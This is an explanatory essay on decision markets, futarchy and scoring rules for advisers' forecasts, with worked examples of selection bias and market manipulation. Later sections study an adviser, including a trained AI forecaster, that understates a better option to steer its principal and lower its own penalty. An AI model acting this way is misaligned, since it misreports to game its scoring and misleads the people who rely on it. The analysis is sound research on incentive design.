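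Separate estimates also contain errors, and picking the highest of many estimates tends to favor options that were overestimated. Suppose one option is worth 6.5 and 99 others are worth 5, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The best option then gets the highest estimate only about 18 percent of the time. If the asker averages 16 estimates for each option, the standard deviation of the error falls to 0.25 and the best option almost always has the highest average. Averaging doesn't remove an error shared by every estimate of an option, such as a bonus for sounding familiar.

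Pairwise comparison puts two options side by side, which makes small differences easier to judge but brings back the order. Let s(a) be the model's rating of option a and b its preference for whichever comes first. In a simple model, the log-odds that it picks a over c are

s(a) − s(c) + b if a comes first

s(a) − s(c) − b if c comes first

The average of the two is s(a) − s(c), so asking in both orders cancels the preference. The right wording for the comparison is "Which has the higher expected value?", because "Which will turn out better?" favours reliable options, as Armstrong's contest between safety teams did.

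Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo was about as accurate when it wrote out its chosen option as when it gave a letter (66.7 versus 67.2 percent), and was much less sensitive to the position of the correct answer. For the open models, they instead computed the probability of each option's text separately, which usually lowered accuracy. This is evidence against ranking options by the probability of their text, but the experiment did not test numerical estimates of value. They also cite earlier findings that GPT-4 tended to favour the first of two answers it was judging, so comparing options in only one order is not enough.

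Comparing all pairs of 100 options in both orders takes 9,900 responses. Getting one value estimate for each option and then comparing only the top five this way takes 120, but a bad first estimate could eliminate a good option. Rewording the finalists and comparing them again is a further check that takes few extra responses. If the rewording changes the winner, the model was responding partly to the phrasing.

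## Decision markets and their conditional prices

Estimates from a single language model can all share the same error. A market can draw on many people instead, each of whom can profit by correcting the others. In April 1996, the economist Robin Hanson first proposed using markets to choose between options, as he recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026). He calls these decision markets, and he uses the word futarchy for governing an organisation or a country with them. In a futarchy, voters or owners choose the goal, such as a higher share price, and traders bet on which decisions would serve it.

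### Two markets on a chief executive

Hanson's usual example is a company's board deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive. As he explained to Hanania in *Futarchy*, an ordinary share price is an estimate of the company's value across all the scenarios it might face. The board could add two more markets in the same shares. One cancels every trade unless the board dismisses the chief executive, and the other does so unless it keeps her. If the shares trade at $120 in the dismissal market and $110 in the other, the prices favour dismissal.

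Someone who buys at price x has an expected profit of

P(a) × (E[U | a] − x)

This has the same form as the hospital's reward minus a constant k, with the price in place of k. The hospital had to guess one k for all its treatments, but here each option has its own price. Trading moves that price until the expected profit is zero, at x = E[U | a], whatever the option prior is. In an ideal market, a rare option therefore gets the same price as an equally good common one. In real markets, the options' probabilities still distort prices because they affect which news a price reflects, how much traders gain by correcting it and, in some designs, how the asker calculates it.

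### Good news in the price

Suppose the company's shares will be worth $100 if the board dismisses the chief executive. With her in charge, they will be worth $110 if she is about to win a large contract and $95 if she isn't. Traders put the chance of the contract at 20 percent, so on their information the expected value of a share if she stays is 0.2 × $110 + 0.8 × $95 = $98, and dismissal is better.

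But the board knows about the contract and will keep her only if it is coming. Trades in the "keep" market then stand only if the contract is coming, so the price there is $110. An outsider who mistook the two prices for the effects of the two choices would keep her, even though keeping her is worth $2 less on average.

Hanson calls this decision selection bias. His *Decision Selection Bias* draws the possibilities as an oval, with the share value if the chief executive is dismissed on one axis and the share value if the chief executive stays on the other. Traders consider all points in the oval equally likely, while the board knows which point is the true one. Each conditional price is an average over the part of the oval where the board takes that option. These two averages can favour one option even when the centre of the whole oval, which represents what traders know, favours the other.

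Hanson chose that oval to produce a bad case. In most of the other ovals he drew, the prices and the centre favoured the same option, so he considers the problem rare. But real decisions may not resemble evenly filled ovals, and the drawings don't measure how often boards act on information that traders lack.

The selection effect can also come from outside the organisation. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) describes a hypothetical American election in which the risk of a nuclear attack is 2/7 whichever candidate takes office. The probability of an attack conditional on each candidate winning still differs, because the circumstances that affect the risk also affect the vote. A voter who relied on these conditional probabilities would wrongly conclude that electing one of the candidates would make an attack less likely.

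### Errors that nobody gains by correcting

Suppose a share pays 100 points if an option succeeds and nothing if it fails. The share trades at 50 points, its true value is 60, and the prior probability that the asker takes the option is 1 percent. A buyer gains 10 points on average if the asker takes the option and gets a refund otherwise, so the expected gain is 0.1 points.

The buyer also loses interest while the market holds the money. If the market holds 50 points for six months and savings earn 4 percent a year, the buyer loses one point of interest, ten times the expected gain. To profit, a trader would have to correct an error of more than 100 points, which is larger than the whole scale. If the market instead returns the money after a week whenever the asker rejects the option, traders can profit by correcting errors of more than about five points.

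*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the newsletter of the prediction site Manifold, raises the same objection. Its example is a market on whether there will be a war by 2030 if a certain candidate wins. The price is 50 percent, a trader believes the probability is 80 percent, and the candidate has an even chance of winning. According to the article, the trade isn't worth making when savings earn 4 percent. But the expected gain on a 50-cent share is 15 cents, while 50 cents in savings would earn about 11 cents in interest over five years. The objection is much stronger for a candidate with a 10 percent chance of winning, because the expected gain is then only 3 cents.

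An exchange can reduce the interest cost by letting traders use the same money in several markets at once. Hanson's *Conditional Markets*, the slides for a 2002 talk, splits one dollar into a dollar payable if an army moves its troops and a dollar payable if it doesn't. With 100 options, a trader could use one deposit in all 100 markets, since only one of them will take effect.

The asker can also subsidise trading. Hanson's slides describe an automatic trader, built from a proper scoring rule, that pays each person the score of the new price minus the score of the previous one. Making the stakes 100 times as large for an option with a 1 percent prior costs no more on average, because the asker rarely has to pay. This is inverse-probability weighting again, with the same rare, large payments. The subsidy can make research on unlikely options worthwhile, but it doesn't reduce the problem of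 lost interest, because larger trades tie up proportionally more money.

### Ratios of small prices

Some designs avoid refunds altogether. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) proposes four linked shares, one for each combination of decision A or B with a good or bad outcome. The asker then computes

P(good | A) = P(good and A) / P(A)

People can also use election markets to estimate a candidate's chances of winning the general election if nominated, by dividing the price of "nominated and elected" by the price of "nominated". Suppose a long shot's "nominated" trades at 2 cents and "nominated and elected" at 1 cent, a ratio of 50 percent. If each price may be wrong by half a cent, the true ratio could be from 0.5 / 2.5 = 20 percent to 1.5 / 1.5 = 100 percent. For a front-runner with prices of 40 and 20 cents, the same errors give a range of only 48 to 52 percent.

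Errors of half a cent can easily persist. Someone who sells a 2-cent contract must set aside another 98 cents to cover a possible payout. If the contract is really worth 1.5 cents, the seller's expected gain is half a cent, but the 98 cents could earn almost 4 cents in a year at 4 percent interest. Cheap contracts therefore tend to stay overpriced, which makes long shots look more electable than they are. If both of the long shot's prices are half a cent too high, the true ratio is 0.5 / 1.5, or 33 percent, instead of 1 / 2, or 50 percent.

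A party that chose the candidate with the highest ratio would also tend to pick an unlikely candidate whose ratio was too high because of pricing errors. Markets with refunds avoid the division, but their traders have little reason to correct the price of an unlikely option.

### Dynomight's coins

One response to selection effects is to base the decision on the prices alone. If everyone knows that the board will follow the prices whatever it learns about the contract, traders no longer have a reason to pay $110 in the "keep" market.

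In June 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued that this does not solve the problem, because prices respond to news too. In one example, a market trades shares in two coins. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 percent chance that it always lands heads. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per share if it lands heads, and refunds all trades on the other coin.

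If the organiser had to choose immediately, A would be the better coin. But suppose traders will find out which kind of coin B is before the market closes. If B always lands heads, its price will rise to $1, the organiser will flip it and the shares will pay out. If B always lands tails, its price will fall and everyone who bought earlier will get a refund. Someone who buys B's shares at 90 cents gains 10 cents in the first case and loses nothing in the second. B's shares are therefore worth almost $1, although A is more likely to land heads.

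The news need not be certain. If it arrives with probability q, and B would otherwise stay ahead, the fair price of B is

0.59 / (1 − 0.41q)

The denominator is the probability that the organiser flips B. The price exceeds 60 cents when q is above about 4 percent, so a small chance of news can reverse the ranking of two closely matched options.

Dynomight also claimed that no change to the payouts can fix this. Suppose trades stand only if the closing price is above some threshold and are refunded otherwise. Two traders agree that there is a 50 percent chance of this, and that the option would then have an 80 percent chance of succeeding. If the price doesn't close above the threshold, one trader thinks the option would have a 20 percent chance and the other thinks 60, so their overall estimates are 50 and 70 percent. But trades are refunded in that case, so any contract has the same expected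 payout for both traders, and no payout formula can lead both to bid their true estimates.

A reader found a gap in the first version of the proof, which assumed only that the two traders expected the same average outcome when trades stand. Dynomight fixed this by requiring the traders to agree fully about prices and outcomes in those cases. Another reader objected that the asker needs only the right ranking, not a correct estimate for each option. The proof does not settle this, but the coin example shows that rankings can also be wrong. The proof also assumes that a low price always leads to a refund, so it does not apply if the asker sometimes takes the option anyway.

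### A real market on the two coins

Bolton Bailey turned the thought experiment into real markets on Manifold, where users trade with play money. Bailey opened one market for each coin and arranged for everyone to learn B's true nature 24 hours before closing.

The newsletter reports that traders soon pushed B up to 90 percent. Another user tried to correct the gap by adding markets on the prices of these markets, but it remained. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight's own report that everyone knew A was more likely to land heads, yet they bid B far above it. Dynomight also acknowledged that the prices did reflect causal effects by the time the market closed.

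The early prices were therefore misleading, but only someone who acted on them would have chosen the worse coin. The procedure worked well for someone who wanted heads. Flipping B if it always lands heads, and A otherwise, gives heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 ≈ 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for always flipping A.

Dynomight then described a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day, the organiser draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes, and if it is 2, everyone learns B's nature. These are equally likely to happen first, so q is one half and B's fair price stays at 74 cents until one of them happens. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B, although A would have been better. With the original coins, this lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But the organiser would also choose B over a coin that lands heads 73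 percent of the time, which would lower the chance by 14 points.

### What divides Hanson and Dynomight

Hanson agrees that prices are badly biased in both versions. He attributes the bias to traders setting a price before news arrives, and somebody then making a decision that depends on the news. He says he has discussed this problem since 1999 and thinks that organisations can usually avoid it.

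For an asker who doesn't know when to decide, he proposes a separate decision at each possible moment, with "wait" as an extra option. In Dynomight's second version, A would then trade at 60 cents and B at 59. If the asker could wait for the news without losing anything by it, "wait" would trade at about 84 cents. This method gives the right answer, but it needs new markets for every possible decision date, which leaves fewer traders in each. The price of "wait" also depends on how well the later markets will work.

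A commenter on Dynomight's post raised a different objection, that a high price for B is good news only if better-informed people caused it. A trader whose own bid pushes B's price above A's knows that they caused it, so they should value B at 59 cents. Dynomight accepted this for a trader who is certain to bid last, but pointed out that everyone then has a reason to wait until the end. Earlier traders can still expect later ones to know something they don't.

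The Manifold newsletter compares the coin market to gerrymandering, in which carefully drawn districts let a minority win an election. It argues that the example needs exact odds, a scheduled revelation and a decision that follows automatically from the market's prices. But the formula for B's price works with any estimates and a modest chance of news, so the odds need not be exact. The timing of news matters far more. Hanson assumes that an asker can rely on prices set after the last useful news and just before the decision. Dynomight doubts that real markets will be so orderly, and recommends treating their prices as one fallible piece of evidence, like observational statistics.

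The newsletter also describes a test that futarchy won. A user called Tumbles played a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against Manifold's traders. In each round, Tumbles secretly fixed a move, then opened three markets on whether the traders would win the match if they played rock, paper or scissors. The traders played whichever move had the highest price. They won 4–3, but random play would win such a match half the time.

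### A statue that signals prosperity

*futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's remedies fail because a market can create selection effects by itself. Its main example is a proposal to build a giant bronze bull in New York for half a billion dollars. The statue would be a waste of money, but traders may believe the market would approve it only in prosperous times.

Suppose welfare is 100 in good times and 50 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the statue lowers it by 5. If the market approves the statue in 60 percent of good times and 40 percent of bad times, approval makes good times 60 percent likely. The conditional prices are then

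approve: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 − 5 = 75

reject: 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70

Approval of the harmful statue trades 5 higher than rejection. A bailout would have the opposite problem. If it raised welfare by 5 but the market approved it mostly in bad times, approval would trade at 75 and rejection at 80.

The article argues that such beliefs can sustain themselves. A trader with private information that bad times are coming needs to tie up money only in the market that is more likely to take effect in bad times. This is a more efficient use of the trader's money, and the trading helps maintain the association. The association needs no outside cause, and a trader who ignored it and priced only the statue's effect would lose money.

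However, the article's mathematical model assumes that approval is associated with good times and does not derive this from trading. If the prices above were final and public, the market would approve the statue in good and bad times alike, so approval would no longer be a sign of good times. The association holds only if traders' private information about the economy can still change the result after others have set their prices, which is Hanson's sequence with that information as the news.

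### Ford and MetaDAO

There is little evidence from organisations that have used conditional markets. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* cites a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of markets that Ford ran for its employees in the mid-2000s. In some of these markets, employees traded on whether customers would like a proposed car feature if Ford tested it in market research. High prices were roughly accurate, but low and intermediate prices were much too optimistic. Features that traded below their starting price never reached the required level of customer interest.

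The article suggests a selection effect, since employees may have assumed that Ford would test a strange idea only if it had some hidden merit. Weak incentives would explain the pattern equally well. Ford told the researchers that some features never went to customers and that it may have cancelled the trades on them. Someone who bet against an obviously bad feature might then have expected only a refund.

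MetaDAO uses decision markets to govern real startups. According to *where are all the decision markets*, its futarchy-style governance measures success by the price of a startup's token, a tradable digital asset. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of an organisation that is draining its treasury by paying users tens of millions in rewards each week. A contributor proposes cutting the rewards by 70 percent. Traders then buy and sell the token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market, and the proposal passes if the token trades at least 3 percent higher in the pass market.

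Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World* explains that MetaDAO compares average prices, weighting early and late prices equally. Averaging makes it harder to swing a vote with a last-minute purchase, but it gives weight to the early prices, which were the most biased in the coin market. Suppose that market had used average prices over ten days. If B traded at 90 cents for nine days and was revealed on the tenth to always land tails, its average would be 81 cents, and the organiser would still flip it. Traders who foresaw this would stop bidding at about 67 cents, so the outcome depends on whether traders understand the rule.

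### How proposers can profit

Refunds also make it cheap to manipulate the decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites a result of Othman and Sandholm that a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision may gain by getting a worse option chosen. Suppose X is worth 70 and trades at 69, while Y is worth 60 and trades at 30. A trader can earn at most a point per share by buying X. If the trader instead sells X down to 58 and buys Y up to 59 just before closing, the asker takes Y. The trader then holds shares of Y that are worth 60 and were bought for at most 59 each, and the exchange cancels the sales of X, which would have lost money.

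*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) describes five ways that people who propose policies could profit from token markets with a 2 percent threshold. In one, a proposer deliberately uses the selection effect by asking for $600,000 for a marketing campaign before anyone knows whether a major exchange will take part. The exchange has a 20 percent chance of joining. The campaign is worth $1.2 million if it does and $100,000 if it doesn't, so the organisation loses $280,000 on average. But if the proposal passes mainly when the exchange joins, traders will price it as a gain of up to $600,000, which is enough to clear the threshold. Proposers therefore have a reason to leave important details open until trading has begun.

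A proposer can also buy the "pass" token. Suppose the proposer requests $1 million for useless consulting, so the token is worth 0.98 if the proposal passes and 1.00 if it fails. Holding the "pass" price at 1.02 costs the proposer 4 cents for each token bought. If other traders sell 10 million tokens, the proposer loses $400,000 on the trades and still makes a profit of $600,000. If the proposal fails anyway, the exchange refunds the trades, and the proposer loses little more than the cost of submitting it. Opponents would have to sell 25 million tokens to remove the profit.

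Someone who asks for $300,000 to do useful work can use the same tactic to get the money without doing the work. In the article's example, the work costs $180,000, and supporting the price without doing it costs 3 cents for each token that opponents sell. If opponents sell 4 million tokens, the proposer skips the work because supporting the price costs only $120,000. At 10 million tokens it would cost $300,000, so the proposer does the work.

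Vague proposals discourage opponents from trading. A sceptic might see a 60 percent chance of gaining $26,000 by betting against a secretive deal and a 40 percent chance of losing $60,000 if the hidden terms turn out to be good. The bet would lose $8,400 on average, so the sceptic stays out despite thinking the deal is probably bad.

Finally, a supplier can threaten to harm the organisation if its proposal fails. If the threat lowers the "fail" price from 1.00 to 0.965, an overpriced grant with a "pass" price of 0.99 clears the threshold. Both prices are accurate given the threat. The organisation would do better with a policy of never giving in to threats, but a market on a single proposal cannot commit the organisation to that policy.

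These examples are hypothetical and use assumed numbers. A reader replied that traders would resist more strongly than the article's author supposes, and described a person who had asked Kleros, a blockchain dispute-resolution project, to hire them at an inflated wage. The direct cost might have been 1 or 2 percent of the token's value, but the reader would have discounted the token by 5 to 10 percent if the proposal passed, because its passing would show that others could extract money too. Here the selection effect protects the organisation. The author answered that removing selection effects would weaken this protection, while keeping them would let proposers exploit them in other ways.

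### Occasional random decisions

The most reliable cure for selection effects is to randomize the decision, which also worked for the hospital and the oracle. Hanson suggests rolling two dice and, if both show one, flipping a coin to decide. Traders bet only on what happens in those cases. Neither the board's secrets nor later news can affect a coin flip, so the prices estimate E[U | do(a)].

Trades on an option must settle only when that option is chosen at random. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates what happens if 5 percent of decisions are random but ordinary decisions also settle trades. In the statue example, the market would approve the statue in 59.5 percent of good times instead of 60 percent, and the statue would still lead by 4.5 points, down from 5.

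Using only the dice cases makes the incentives very weak. Two ones come up once in 36 rolls on average, and the coin then picks each option half the time, so trades on an option stand once in 72 decisions. Correcting a ten-point error therefore earns a trader only 0.14 points on average. The asker can limit the interest cost by rolling the dice and refunding the money as soon as trading ends. Larger stakes would restore the expected gain, but Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, warn that small probabilities lead to highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for the asker.

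Weak incentives also make manipulation easier. The article on parasitism describes a hypothetical contractor, Pork Inc., bidding for government work when 1 percent of decisions are random and officials otherwise pick the contractor with the higher market price 80 percent of the time. By pushing up its own price, Pork would win the contract 79 percent of the time and risk its trading money only 0.5 percent of the time, so it could afford to risk about 158 times the contract's value. A rival trader who found a 10 percent pricing error would earn an average of 0.05 percent per market, which is less than a savings account pays, even with weekly refunds.

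The article also claims that prices would become merely conditional again if officials used them in any regular way. This doesn't follow, because if the exchange cancels every trade in the ordinary cases, what officials do in those cases cannot change what an honest trader should pay. However, too few honest traders may bother to trade.

The asker also has to carry out the coin's choice. For the chief executive, a wrong choice costs $2 a share and happens once in 72 decisions, so the average cost is about 3 cents a share. If the coin could choose a disastrous policy, the average harm could be enormous. Hanson therefore suggests randomizing in one direction only, by rejecting at random 5 percent of the proposals that the market approves, since failing to make a change usually does less harm than making a bad one. He says this should give good estimates for rejection but may leave the estimates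 for approval biased.

A reader asked whether trades would have to depend on the random rejection itself. If the market approves 50 of 100 proposals, random rejection adds 2.5 to the 50 that the market turned down, so fewer than 5 percent of all rejections are random. The price for rejection would therefore barely change unless the exchange settled trades only on the random rejections, as the reader suggested.

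### Shared information and fixed times

The asker can leave out the lottery if the decision-makers know nothing that traders don't. Hanson recommends that decision-makers publish their information or trade on it. In the chief executive example, a board that followed uninformed prices would dismiss her and get $100 a share. If board members trade on what they know about the contract, the prices favour the right choice in each case, and the average value per share is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 110 = $102.

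Publishing a contract before it is signed might ruin the deal, and outsiders may stop trading if they expect to lose money to board members. People who both trade and decide could also choose whichever option makes their own bets pay. Requiring the board to follow the prices prevents this, but the board must then ignore anything it learns later.

A fixed decision time deals with news that arrives after trading. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends measuring prices over a short, announced period and paying more for information just before that period, so that traders reveal what they know in time to affect those prices. This is the opposite of averaging prices over the whole life of a market. But a rich trader can dominate a short period more easily, and the asker must resist postponing the decision when something important comes up. If traders expect a postponement, they will again price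 in the news it would bring.

None of these measures stops proposers from making threats or promises they don't intend to keep. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends that reviewers reject vague or threatening proposals before trading starts, but concedes that the reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block rivals' good ones.

Wang and Pfeiffer avoid the lottery in another way. The asker obtains a private clue about one of the options, such as an independent test result, and pays forecasters for predicting the clue instead of the outcome. Since the asker sees the clue whichever option is chosen, the payment does not depend on the decision, and the asker can always take the option that looks best. In their simulations with two options, each clue was right two thirds of the time, and the trained forecasters did about as well as an ideal calculation that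 used everyone's information. The clue must be related to the outcome, and forecasters must not be able to influence it. If the clue comes from a reviewer who distrusts unusual options, forecasters earn the most by predicting that distrust.

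## One adviser paid for accurate forecasts

An asker with one adviser can pay for forecasts without a market. The adviser forecasts the result of every option. The asker takes the option with the best forecast, then scores that forecast against what happened. The hospital in the first example also collected a forecast for every treatment, but its doctors chose treatments without looking at the forecasts. Here the forecasts determine the choice, so the adviser can influence which of its forecasts the asker scores.

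### Understating the better option

Suppose a company wants to win a contract and can submit either a custom bid or a standard one. The adviser knows that the custom bid has a 50 percent chance of winning and the standard bid a 10 percent chance. The company penalises the adviser by the squared error of the forecast, counting a win as one and a loss as zero.

If the adviser reports 0.5 and 0.1, the company submits the custom bid. The forecast misses by 0.5 whether the bid wins or loses, so the penalty is always 0.25. Now suppose the adviser reports 0.05 for the custom bid and 0.1 for the standard one. The company submits the standard bid, and the expected penalty is

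0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

The adviser is not penalized for the false forecast, because the company never finds out how the custom bid would have done. The forecast cuts the adviser's penalty by almost two thirds but lowers the company's chance of winning from 50 to 10 percent.

The company can't discover this by checking the adviser's record. Over many such contracts, its standard bids would win one time in ten, as forecast. Boeken and colleagues call such forecasts observationally correct, meaning they are right about every option the asker might take after seeing them. They are not counterfactually correct, because they are wrong about an option the asker won't take.

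Sometimes the adviser has no reason to mislead the company. The expected penalty for an honest forecast of p is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. If the custom bid had a 95 percent chance of winning, its penalty would average 0.0475, and the adviser would want the company to submit it. The adviser gains by recommending the worse bid only when the better bid's chance of winning is closer to one half than the worse bid's.

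### What Othman and Sandholm proved

Switching from squared error to another common score, such as the logarithmic score, does not solve the problem. Both scores are symmetric, which means they treat success and failure alike. For example, a forecast of 0.9 earns as much after a success as a forecast of 0.1 earns after a failure. *Beyond Self-Resolution* restates Othman and Sandholm's 2010 theorem that, if the asker always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric score ensures that the adviser does best by getting the best option chosen and forecasting its result honestly.

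This is because, for any strictly proper score, the expected score for an honest forecast is a strictly convex function of p. If the score is also symmetric, the two halves of its graph are mirror images, so the lowest point is at one half. An adviser with a symmetric score therefore always prefers an option with a 10 percent chance of success to one with a 50 percent chance.

An asymmetric score can work. For example, the company could give the adviser one point if the bid wins and, win or lose, subtract the squared error of the forecast. The expected score for an honest forecast is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is 0.25 for the custom bid and 0.01 for the standard one. The adviser now wants the company to submit the better bid, and gets the highest expected score only by forecasting its chances honestly. Othman and Sandholm constructed scores with these two properties, according to *Eliciting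 Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014).

But the company still can't rely on what the adviser says about the bid it rejects. Suppose two advisers both think the custom bid has a 50 percent chance, but one thinks the standard bid has a 10 percent chance and the other thinks it has 5 percent. The company would submit the custom bid after either forecast, and the advisers agree on that bid's chance, so they expect the same score from each forecast. If one adviser expects a higher score for saying 10 percent than for saying 5, so does the other, which means they can't both do strictly better by being honest. So no scoring method can make honesty about every option strictly best if the asker never tries some of them.

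Paying an adviser for improving on an earlier forecast, as markets do, changes which option she favours. Chen and colleagues show that the last forecaster then gains by steering the asker to the option whose forecast she has improved most, even if she knows another option is better. The trader who pushed the price of Y above that of X just before closing profited in the same way.

When the asker uses some other rule to choose, the adviser may even give a false forecast for the option that the asker takes. Suppose a health service will pay for an expensive drug only if the forecast recovery rate is at least 92 percent. The true rate is 90 percent, and a cheap drug has a rate of 60 percent. If the adviser forecasts honestly, the service chooses the cheap drug and the adviser's expected penalty is 0.24. If the adviser forecasts 92 percent for the expensive drug, the service chooses that drug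 and the expected penalty falls to 0.09 + 0.02² = 0.0904. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can fail in this way if the asker may choose by any rule, even one that always gives every option some chance of being chosen.

### Giving every option a chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues found a fix that works if the asker is willing to choose partly at random. The asker gives every option some chance of being chosen, then divides each score by the chance that the chosen option had. This is called inverse-probability weighting.

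Suppose the company submits the bid with the better forecast 99 percent of the time and the other bid 1 percent. The table shows the adviser's expected penalty for forecasting honestly and for reporting 0.05 instead of 0.5 for the custom bid.

| How the company chooses and scores | Honest | Understated |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the best forecast | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Random 1 percent of the time, ordinary score | 0.248 | 0.094 |
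| Random 1 percent of the time, score divided by chance | 0.34 | 0.54 |

Randomness alone barely changes the incentives, because the company rarely tests the false forecast. After the division, the expected penalty equals the total penalty the adviser would face if the company tested both bids. Steering can't reduce this total, so the adviser does best by being honest about both bids.

Bad choices do little harm here, lowering the chance of winning from 50 to 49.6 percent. They would do much more harm if one of the options were a disaster.

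The weighting also makes the scores noisy, as it did for the hospital. The honest adviser's penalty averages 0.34, but about once in 1,000 contracts the company will submit the standard bid at random and win, and the penalty will be 0.81 / 0.01 = 81.

The largest possible scores grow as random choices become rarer. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues prove that the asker's worst-case loss grows without limit as an option's chance approaches zero. They also calculate the smallest chances that a budget allows. Suppose the asker has ten options, a budget of $50,000, and would pay at most $1,000 for any forecast before dividing by the chosen option's chance. Each option then needs a chance of at least 2 percent, which leaves 82 percent for the best one. With a budget of $10,000, each option needs a 10 percent chance, so the asker has to ignore the forecasts and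 choose at random.

The adviser must also believe that the asker will go through with the lottery. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would hire the slower of two developers just to keep the adviser honest. Once the forecasts are in, the manager gains by skipping the lottery. An adviser who expects this has the same reason to lie as before. The asker could let someone else run the lottery, but would still have to accept its result.

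### Subtracting the unpredictability

An asker who makes the same kind of decision many times can instead estimate how unpredictable each option is and correct the score for it. Boeken and colleagues give a formula for outcomes that are either successes or failures. If the asker takes an option n times, the share of successes is s, and the forecast was f, the penalty per case is

(s − f)² − s(1 − s) / (n − 1)

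The first term is above zero on average even for a perfect forecast, because s varies by chance. The second term estimates that excess and removes it. Suppose the company submits 50 standard bids after a forecast of 0.1 and wins seven. The first term is 0.0016 and the second is about 0.0025, so the penalty is −0.0009. Over many such batches, the penalty averages (p − f)², which is zero for an honest forecast of any option.

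Predictable options then have no advantage, but the adviser still gains nothing by being honest. If it understates the custom bid, the company submits only standard bids, and the average penalty is again zero. Honesty becomes strictly best only if the company also tries every option. Unlike dividing the scores, this method doesn't require the company to know each option's chance of being chosen, though it needs at least two results for each option it scores.

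Some ways of training an AI system reward steering, and others don't. Suppose developers record outcomes while one version of a model is in use, then train the next version to fit those records. The new version can't lower its error by changing the company's choices, because the company has already made them. Boeken and colleagues show that repeating this training leads to correct forecasts for the options the asker takes, as long as forecasts affect outcomes only through the choice of option. But if developers try out several versions and keep the one with the lowest error in use, they will tend to keep one that steers.

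Fitting the records doesn't correct every mistake, though. If an early version happens to put the custom bid at 0.05, the company will never submit one, and no later record will show that the forecast was too low.

### Paying in line with the outcome

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, avoid random choices by asking for less. The adviser names one option and forecasts its value, the asker always takes that option, and the payment depends on the forecast and the outcome. The simplest such payment is a fixed share of the outcome, which gives the adviser a reason to name the best option but no reason to forecast its value correctly. To reward both, the asker can pay

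S = g(f) + (U − f) × g′(f)

Here f is the forecast, U is the outcome, and g is an increasing function that curves upwards. Armstrong proposed the same formula for his oracle. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if g may also be straight or flat, every payment that never rewards bad advice or a false forecast has this form, apart from some degenerate cases.

To see why it works, let m be the true expected value of the option the adviser names. The expected payment is g(f) + (m − f) × g′(f), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at f. Since g curves upwards, the tangent lies below g everywhere except at f, so the adviser earns the most by setting f equal to m. The expected payment is then g(m), which is highest for the best option.

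With g(x) = x²/2, the payment is f × U − f²/2. For the hospital's four treatments, whose means are 5, 9, 4 and 1, honest forecasts earn an expected 12.5 for A, 40.5 for B, 8 for C and 0.5 for D, so the adviser names B and forecasts 9. If it named B but forecast 7, it would expect only 38.5.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe the payment as a sale of shares. Suppose the hospital sells shares that each pay a dollar per point of recovery, and the price rises steadily from zero, so the ninth share costs about $9. An adviser that expects a recovery of 9 buys nine shares for a total of $40.50 and expects to receive $81. The number of shares it buys reveals its forecast, and owning them gives it a reason to name the best treatment.

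### Why the priors drop out

This payment is half the score U² − (U − f)², which led the hospital's adviser to name A when the doctor ignored its answer. Now the hospital gives whichever treatment the adviser names, so the patient receives that treatment with probability one, and this probability no longer favours common treatments.

Always following the advice also removes selection effects. The adviser's payment depends on the outcome its recommendation causes, so its forecast is an estimate of E[U | do(a)]. In the surgery example, the adviser would correctly recommend surgery.

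The distortion returns if the hospital sometimes overrules the adviser. Suppose it always accepts A but accepts B only a quarter of the time, and pays nothing when it refuses. The adviser then expects 12.5 for naming A and about 10.1 for naming B, so it names A. Giving the adviser a fixed share of the recovery whichever treatment the patient receives only partly fixes this. If the hospital gives A whenever it refuses the advice, naming B leads to an average recovery of 0.25 × 9 + 0.75 × 5 = 6, while naming a treatment worth 7 that the hospital accepts 90 percent of the time leads to 6.8. Naming that treatment is the most useful recommendation to a hospital that behaves this way, but it isn't the best treatment.

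Oesterheld and Conitzer also allow for information that the asker receives before choosing, such as the result of a blood test at the hospital. The adviser recommends a treatment for each possible test result, and receives shares that pay only if that result occurs. The probability of a positive test affects the expected payment for every treatment equally, because the hospital tests patients before treating them. A later event that depends on the treatment, such as a patient returning for a check-up, would still distort the advice, as in the first example.

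### What the asker gives up

The adviser forecasts only the option it recommends, whereas the scheme with random choices yields forecasts for all of them. The asker also learns only that option's expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that if a payment rule always leads the adviser to recommend the best option, it cannot also strictly reward accuracy about anything besides expected value, such as the variance or the chance of a complete cure. Such a reward would favour predictable options, as it did when the hospital's adviser named treatment D.

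One way around this limit is to reward accuracy only slightly. Suppose the hospital pays the adviser the patient's recovery minus w times the squared error of the forecast. An honest adviser expects to receive the mean recovery minus w times the variance, which is 9 − 9w for B, 5 − 4w for A and 1 for D. It names B if w is below 0.8, A if w is between 0.8 and 1, and D if w is above 1.

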